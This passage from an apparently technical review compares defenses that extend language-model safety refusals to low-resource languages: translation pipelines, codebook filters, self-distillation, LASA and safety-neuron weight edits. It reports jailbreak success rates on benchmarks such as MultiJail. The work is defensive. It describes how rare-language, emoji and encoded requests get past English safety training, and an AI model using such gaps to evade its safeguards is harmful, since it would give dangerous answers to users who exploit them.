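Researchers should measure how often the model refuses harmless requests at the same settings, including harmless requests that sound dangerous. Russinovich rejected settings that increased how often agents stopped acting on ordinary tasks. The same rule would be sensible for the gate and the clamp.

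The final test should use new prompts and run only once, after the researchers have finalized every setting. In Russinovich's study, an alternative version of the defense won every comparison during development but lost its lead in the final test. The test also needs enough cases to detect rare failures, because a patient attacker needs only one success. Even if none of 52 attacks succeeds, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends to about 7%.

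## Translation, filters and further training as alternatives

Besides changing hidden states, a provider can extend a model's English safety training to other inputs by translating requests into English, screening them with a separate filter, or changing the model's weights. In one set of experiments on four models, supplying an English translation and training the model further each sharply reduced harmful answers. Adding a refusal direction to the hidden states had almost no effect, but the researchers probably set up the steering badly.

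### Translating requests into English

The simplest pipeline translates each request into English and runs an English safety check on the translation. If the request passes, the model answers the original. In a more thorough version, the model answers the translation, and the system translates the answer back. Neither version needs access to the model's weights or hidden states. For images and speech, a caption or transcript can replace the translation, as captions do in ECSO.

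Liang and colleagues object that translation can lose the harmful part of a request, carries its errors over into the answer, and slows the system down. The first objection is most serious for rare languages, where machine translation tends to be worst.

Translation often raised accuracy more than INCLINE did, but refusals also depend on the language of the answer. *English as Defense Proxy* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in ten languages. (Different researchers wrote *The Uncontrolled Variable* and *STEERPROBE*.) The table shows attack success in low-resource languages.

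| Language of the request | Language of the answer | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-LLM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource | Low-resource | 18.8% | 28.0% |
| English | Low-resource | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| Low-resource | English | 2.9% | 4.1% |

Translating only the request helps a little on Llama and hardly at all on DeepSeek. Having the model answer in English helps far more, even when the request stays in the original language. The models therefore seem to detect much of the harm in these requests but fail to refuse when answering in the original language, which supports the account of Aziz and colleagues. A system could tell the model to answer in English and translate only the answer, which avoids the risk that translation drops the harmful part of the request. However, the test included only requests for which the model followed the language instruction in all three settings.

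Zhang and colleagues also turned this finding into a training method. They trained models to refuse in another language when given a harmful English request and an instruction to answer in that language. The trained models resisted over 99% of MultiJail attacks and kept about 95% of their average task performance.

### Filters outside the model

A filter can block a request before it reaches the model. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, tested one that compares each request with a fixed "codebook" of 13,811 harmful English prompts. A multilingual embedding model, which gives sentences with similar meanings similar vectors, converts the request x and every codebook prompt c into vectors of length 1. The filter then finds the closest match:

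s(x) = max over c of f(x) · f(c)

If s reaches a threshold, the filter blocks the request. The filter needs no training or translation, and it works with models available only over the internet.

The researchers tested the filter on English prompts and on machine translations into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. The last column shows the average fall in successful attacks on three models.

| Test set | AUC, English | AUC, translated | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms | Fall in successful attacks |
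|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection-safety | 0.83 | 0.77–0.81 | 20–26% | 96% |
| Safe-guard-prompt-injection | 0.99 | 0.85–0.88 | 79–92% | 50% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.62 | 0.66–0.70 | 14–23% | 44% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.62 | 0.59–0.63 | 3–6% | 19% |

The filter works well on the second set, where attacks follow familiar templates, and it keeps most of that ability when the attacks are translated. It works poorly on JailbreakBench and Aegis, which contain more varied requests. It does just as badly on them in English, so language is not the main problem. A codebook of known attacks is much better at detecting translated copies of old attacks than new kinds of harm.

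The 96% figure is hard to believe, since the filter caught at most 26% of the attacks in that set at the strict threshold. A much looser threshold would explain the difference. In another test on the same set, the filter caught 98% of English attacks but also blocked 80% of harmless English prompts. The codebook also came from the same collection as this test set.

Russian, Chinese and Arabic are all widely spoken, so these results provide little evidence about Yoruba or Khmer. An embedding model also learns from text that is unevenly distributed across languages, so a filter built on it may have the same gaps as the model it protects.

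### Training a model on its own English behavior

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, use one model in two roles. The *teacher* receives a harmful request in a language such as Bengali, its English version, and an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. The *student* receives only the Bengali request. Training changes the student's weights to bring its next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's, while the teacher stays fixed.

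Some tokens matter more than others for refusal, so the method weights each one:

weight = teacher's certainty × (1 − student's probability for the teacher's top token)

Suppose the teacher has a certainty of 0.9 and its top token is "Sorry". The weight is 0.81 if the student gives that token a probability of 0.1, but 0.09 if the student gives it 0.9. Training therefore concentrates on positions where the teacher's certainty is high and the student gives the teacher's top token a low probability.

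The method needs translated requests but no written answers in any language. Qin and colleagues trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested on ten languages. One pass through the data took two to three hours on a single GPU for each of the two models they timed.

These experiments also bear on how translation compares with steering on refusals, which Faruna names as an open question. The teacher is the original model, given an accurate translation and an instruction to use it. The table shows average attack success on MultiJail, with GPT-4o as the judge for all results. The self-distillation figures are for the version that trains on answers the student writes.

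| Model | No repair | Refusal direction added | English version supplied | Best other training method | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.3% | 20.5% | 5.8% | 12.4% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.7% | 23.5% | 5.7% | 12.4% | 10.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 22.0% | 21.5% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.2% | 22.4% | 3.8% | 6.1% | 2.0% |

Supplying the English version removed more than 70% of successful attacks on every model. Self-distillation did about as well on Qwen2.5 and better on Llama-3, and it doesn't need a translation at run time.

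The steering result conflicts with Wang and colleagues' earlier success using the same kind of vector on Qwen2.5-7B in most languages. In Qin and colleagues' test, the vector lowered Llama-3's accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU from 48.2% to 44.0%, so it affected the model without making it refuse. A badly chosen layer or strength seems the most likely reason, but they do not state which they used. The table is good evidence for translation and training but weak evidence against steering, and it does not include a gate.

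Self-distillation left Llama-3's accuracy unchanged at 48.2%. When the researchers gave the teacher ready-made refusals instead of the English request and reasoning instruction, accuracy fell to 18.6%. They mention tests on harmless requests but give no results from them, so over-refusal could account for part of the safety gain.

This method reduced attack success in Swahili, which was not among the training languages, from 69.5% to 4.1% on Llama-3, but only from 94.9% to 67.6% on Qwen3. Most of the remaining successes on Qwen3 were incoherent replies, which the researchers count as successful attacks. Only 6.7% of replies were actually unsafe. In one example, the trained model identifies the harm in its English reasoning but then fails to write a sensible answer in Swahili.

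### Training at the layer where languages meet

*LASA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that a text and its translations have the most similar hidden states in the middle layers. It groups the hidden states at each layer once by meaning and once by language, calculates a silhouette score for each grouping, and chooses the layer where the meaning score exceeds the language score by the most. In Llama-3.1-8B, this is layer 14 of 32.

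LASA trains a small classifier at that layer to separate harmful from harmless requests in English, Chinese and Korean. It then trains the model to answer using both the request and the classifier's output. The classifier resembles the gate built by Aziz and colleagues, but the model learns how to use the classifier's output instead of receiving a fixed vector. This could help with requests that a gate flags correctly but the model still answers.

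LASA cut average attack success on Llama-3.1-8B from 24.7% to 2.8% across two benchmarks, MultiJail and a translated version of HarmBench. On the Swahili part of MultiJail, it cut attack success on Qwen2.5-7B from 56% to 13%. KTO, the standard training method LASA builds on, left attack success there at 57% when used alone.

The choice of layer matters a great deal. With the classifier at the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, average attack success was 8.0%, worse than KTO's 4.4% without a classifier.

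LASA still depends on what the model understands. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the classifier recognized harm in Swahili more accurately in those that scored higher on general knowledge questions in Swahili. The method also helps less when a model must work out a hidden meaning. On emoji prompts that do not closely resemble their written equivalents, Yang and colleagues reduced attack success from 33% to 11%, while a standard training method called ORPO reduced it to 4%. Encoded requests might cause similar trouble.

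Another approach is to train the model's hidden states to match across languages. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a "Multi-Lingual Consistency" term to the training loss, which rewards the model when the vectors for translations of the same prompt point in the same direction. The method aligns many languages in one update and needs only translated prompts, not answers in rare languages. Bu and colleagues report better multilingual safety with limited effect on general usefulness.

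INCLINE has a similar aim but applies a separate map at run time. The consistency term is also less strict, since two states can satisfy it by pointing the same way even if they differ in length. If a Yoruba state is half as long as its English counterpart, its harmfulness score is 2 instead of 4, below the refusal point of 3 in the worked example. The difference in length may matter less in practice, because models like Llama rescale hidden states before each layer uses them.

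### Changing a small part of the weights

Before editing any weights, Liang and colleagues tried a simple form of borrowing at run time. They multiplied the values of the English safety neurons by a number greater than 1 while the model processed other languages. The model then gave fewer harmful answers, but the reduction varied widely between languages.

They attribute the variation to how many safety neurons each language shares with English. They measure this overlap with *Jaccard similarity*, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. If two languages have 100 safety neurons each and share 20, the similarity is 20/180, or about 0.11. Rare languages generally had less overlap with English. Amplification also does little if a neuron's value is near zero for a Bengali request, because multiplying it leaves it near zero.

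Liang and colleagues therefore edit the weights so that harmful requests in other languages produce values closer to the English ones. Setting the derivative of the loss given earlier to zero yields the edit directly, before they limit its rank:

C = (XᵀX + γSᵀS + λI)⁻¹XᵀG

The ridge term λI guarantees that the inverse exists even with few examples. The calculation needs no gradual training, but it is sensitive to the choice of harmless examples in S. One poor choice raised the share of unsafe answers on Llama-3.2-1B from 28% to 69% and reduced accuracy in mathematics almost to zero.

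They also compared the edit with MPO, a training method meant to make a model prefer safe answers as strongly in other languages as in English. The table shows how many answers to the same 313 Bengali requests the same judge rated unsafe.

| Model | Unchanged | Weight edit | MPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 179 | 144 | 152 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98 | 60 | 25 | 11 |

Training helped far more than the edit on Qwen but slightly less than the edit on Llama. Combining the two worked best on both models, so they evidently fix some different failures.

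*Who Bridges Safety?* chooses which weights to train by tracing connections between safety neurons in neighboring layers. It links two neurons if they tend to be active together on harmful requests, or if changing the first also changes the second. The researchers then trained the model on harmful requests and refusals in English and other languages, but updated only the weights tied to the English pathways, which make up 0.46% to 0.71% of the model. As a control, they trained the same number of random pathways. They also tried *LoRA*, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. The figures are average attack success on MultiJail.

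| Model | Before | Random pathways | LoRA | English safety pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.9% | 9.6% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1% | 26.9% | 24.9% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9% | 9.0% | 5.9% | 5.0% |

On Qwen, nearly all of the improvement depended on choosing the right pathways. On Llama, updating random pathways produced about 85% of the improvement, so the training examples seem to matter more there than which pathways are updated. In a separate test on Gemma, the researchers left each of five languages out of training in turn. Attack success in the omitted language still fell, on average, from 10.1% to 3.9%.

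*Safety Kernel* tests both run-time changes and changes to the weights. Borrowing the shared neurons' values from English and Chinese refusals at run time reduced attack success from 20.2% to 12.0% on Qwen3-8B and from 36.0% to 30.7% on Llama-3.1-8B. Xie and colleagues used this only to test what the neurons do. Their proposed repair changes the weights, using a form of LoRA that can alter only those neurons' outputs. It reduced attack success from 16.4% to 7.5% on Qwen and from 26.5% to 5.3% on Llama. Because the two tests have different starting rates, we cannot tell from them how much better training is than borrowing values.

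Ordinary LoRA lowered attack success slightly more than the restricted version did, to 5.5% on Qwen, but cut accuracy in mathematics from 56.0% to 44.4%. With the restricted version, accuracy was 58.0%. Limiting an update to safety neurons can therefore prevent damage to other abilities, though it makes the model slightly less safe than ordinary LoRA does.

These figures can't be used to rank methods across papers. For the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B on the Bengali part of MultiJail, Yang and colleagues report an attack success rate of 39%, *Who Bridges Safety?* reports 50%, and Xie and colleagues report 66%, even though all three used GPT-4o as the judge. The last two papers also list identical results for several competing methods despite their different starting rates, so the size of their reported gains is less certain.

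### When to borrow and when to train

The options differ in what a provider must have before it can use them.

| Repair | Needed in the target language | Access to the model | Added delay | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | A good translator | None | One or two translations | Switch it off |
| External filter | A filter that covers the language | None | One filter check | Switch it off |
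| Borrowed direction or gate | Nothing, or a few dozen labeled prompts | Hidden states | Very little | Switch it off |
| Weight edit | Translated requests | Weights | None | Restore the old weights |
| Further training | Translated requests, sometimes answers | Weights and enough computing power to train | Usually none | Restore the old weights or remove the added ones |

Borrowing is most useful when a provider discovers a gap in a model that people already use, because borrowing needs little or no data from the new language. The provider can limit the change to requests that the gate flags, whereas further training changes the model's weights and so affects every request. Borrowing is also reversible, but so is further training if the provider keeps a copy of the old weights.

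The best argument for further training is that some models often do not refuse even after receiving the borrowed signal, as Aziz and colleagues found with Qwen and Llama. Training can change how later layers respond to the signal, which improving the gate cannot do. A repair made by training also stays in the weights when other people download the model, although they can still remove it deliberately.

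Training can also build representations that a model lacks, but the methods described here mostly don't attempt this. Self-distillation relies on the model's English safeguards, and LASA's classifier is limited by how well the model can process the language. If a model can barely process Bashkir, it probably needs training on more Bashkir text before any of these methods can help much.

The right alternative depends on why borrowing fails. If harmful and harmless prompts have clearly different scores but the model still answers the harmful ones after the addition, it needs training that changes its response. If the scores overlap, the provider should check whether another direction separates the prompts. If none does, the provider should rely on translation or teach the model more of the language.
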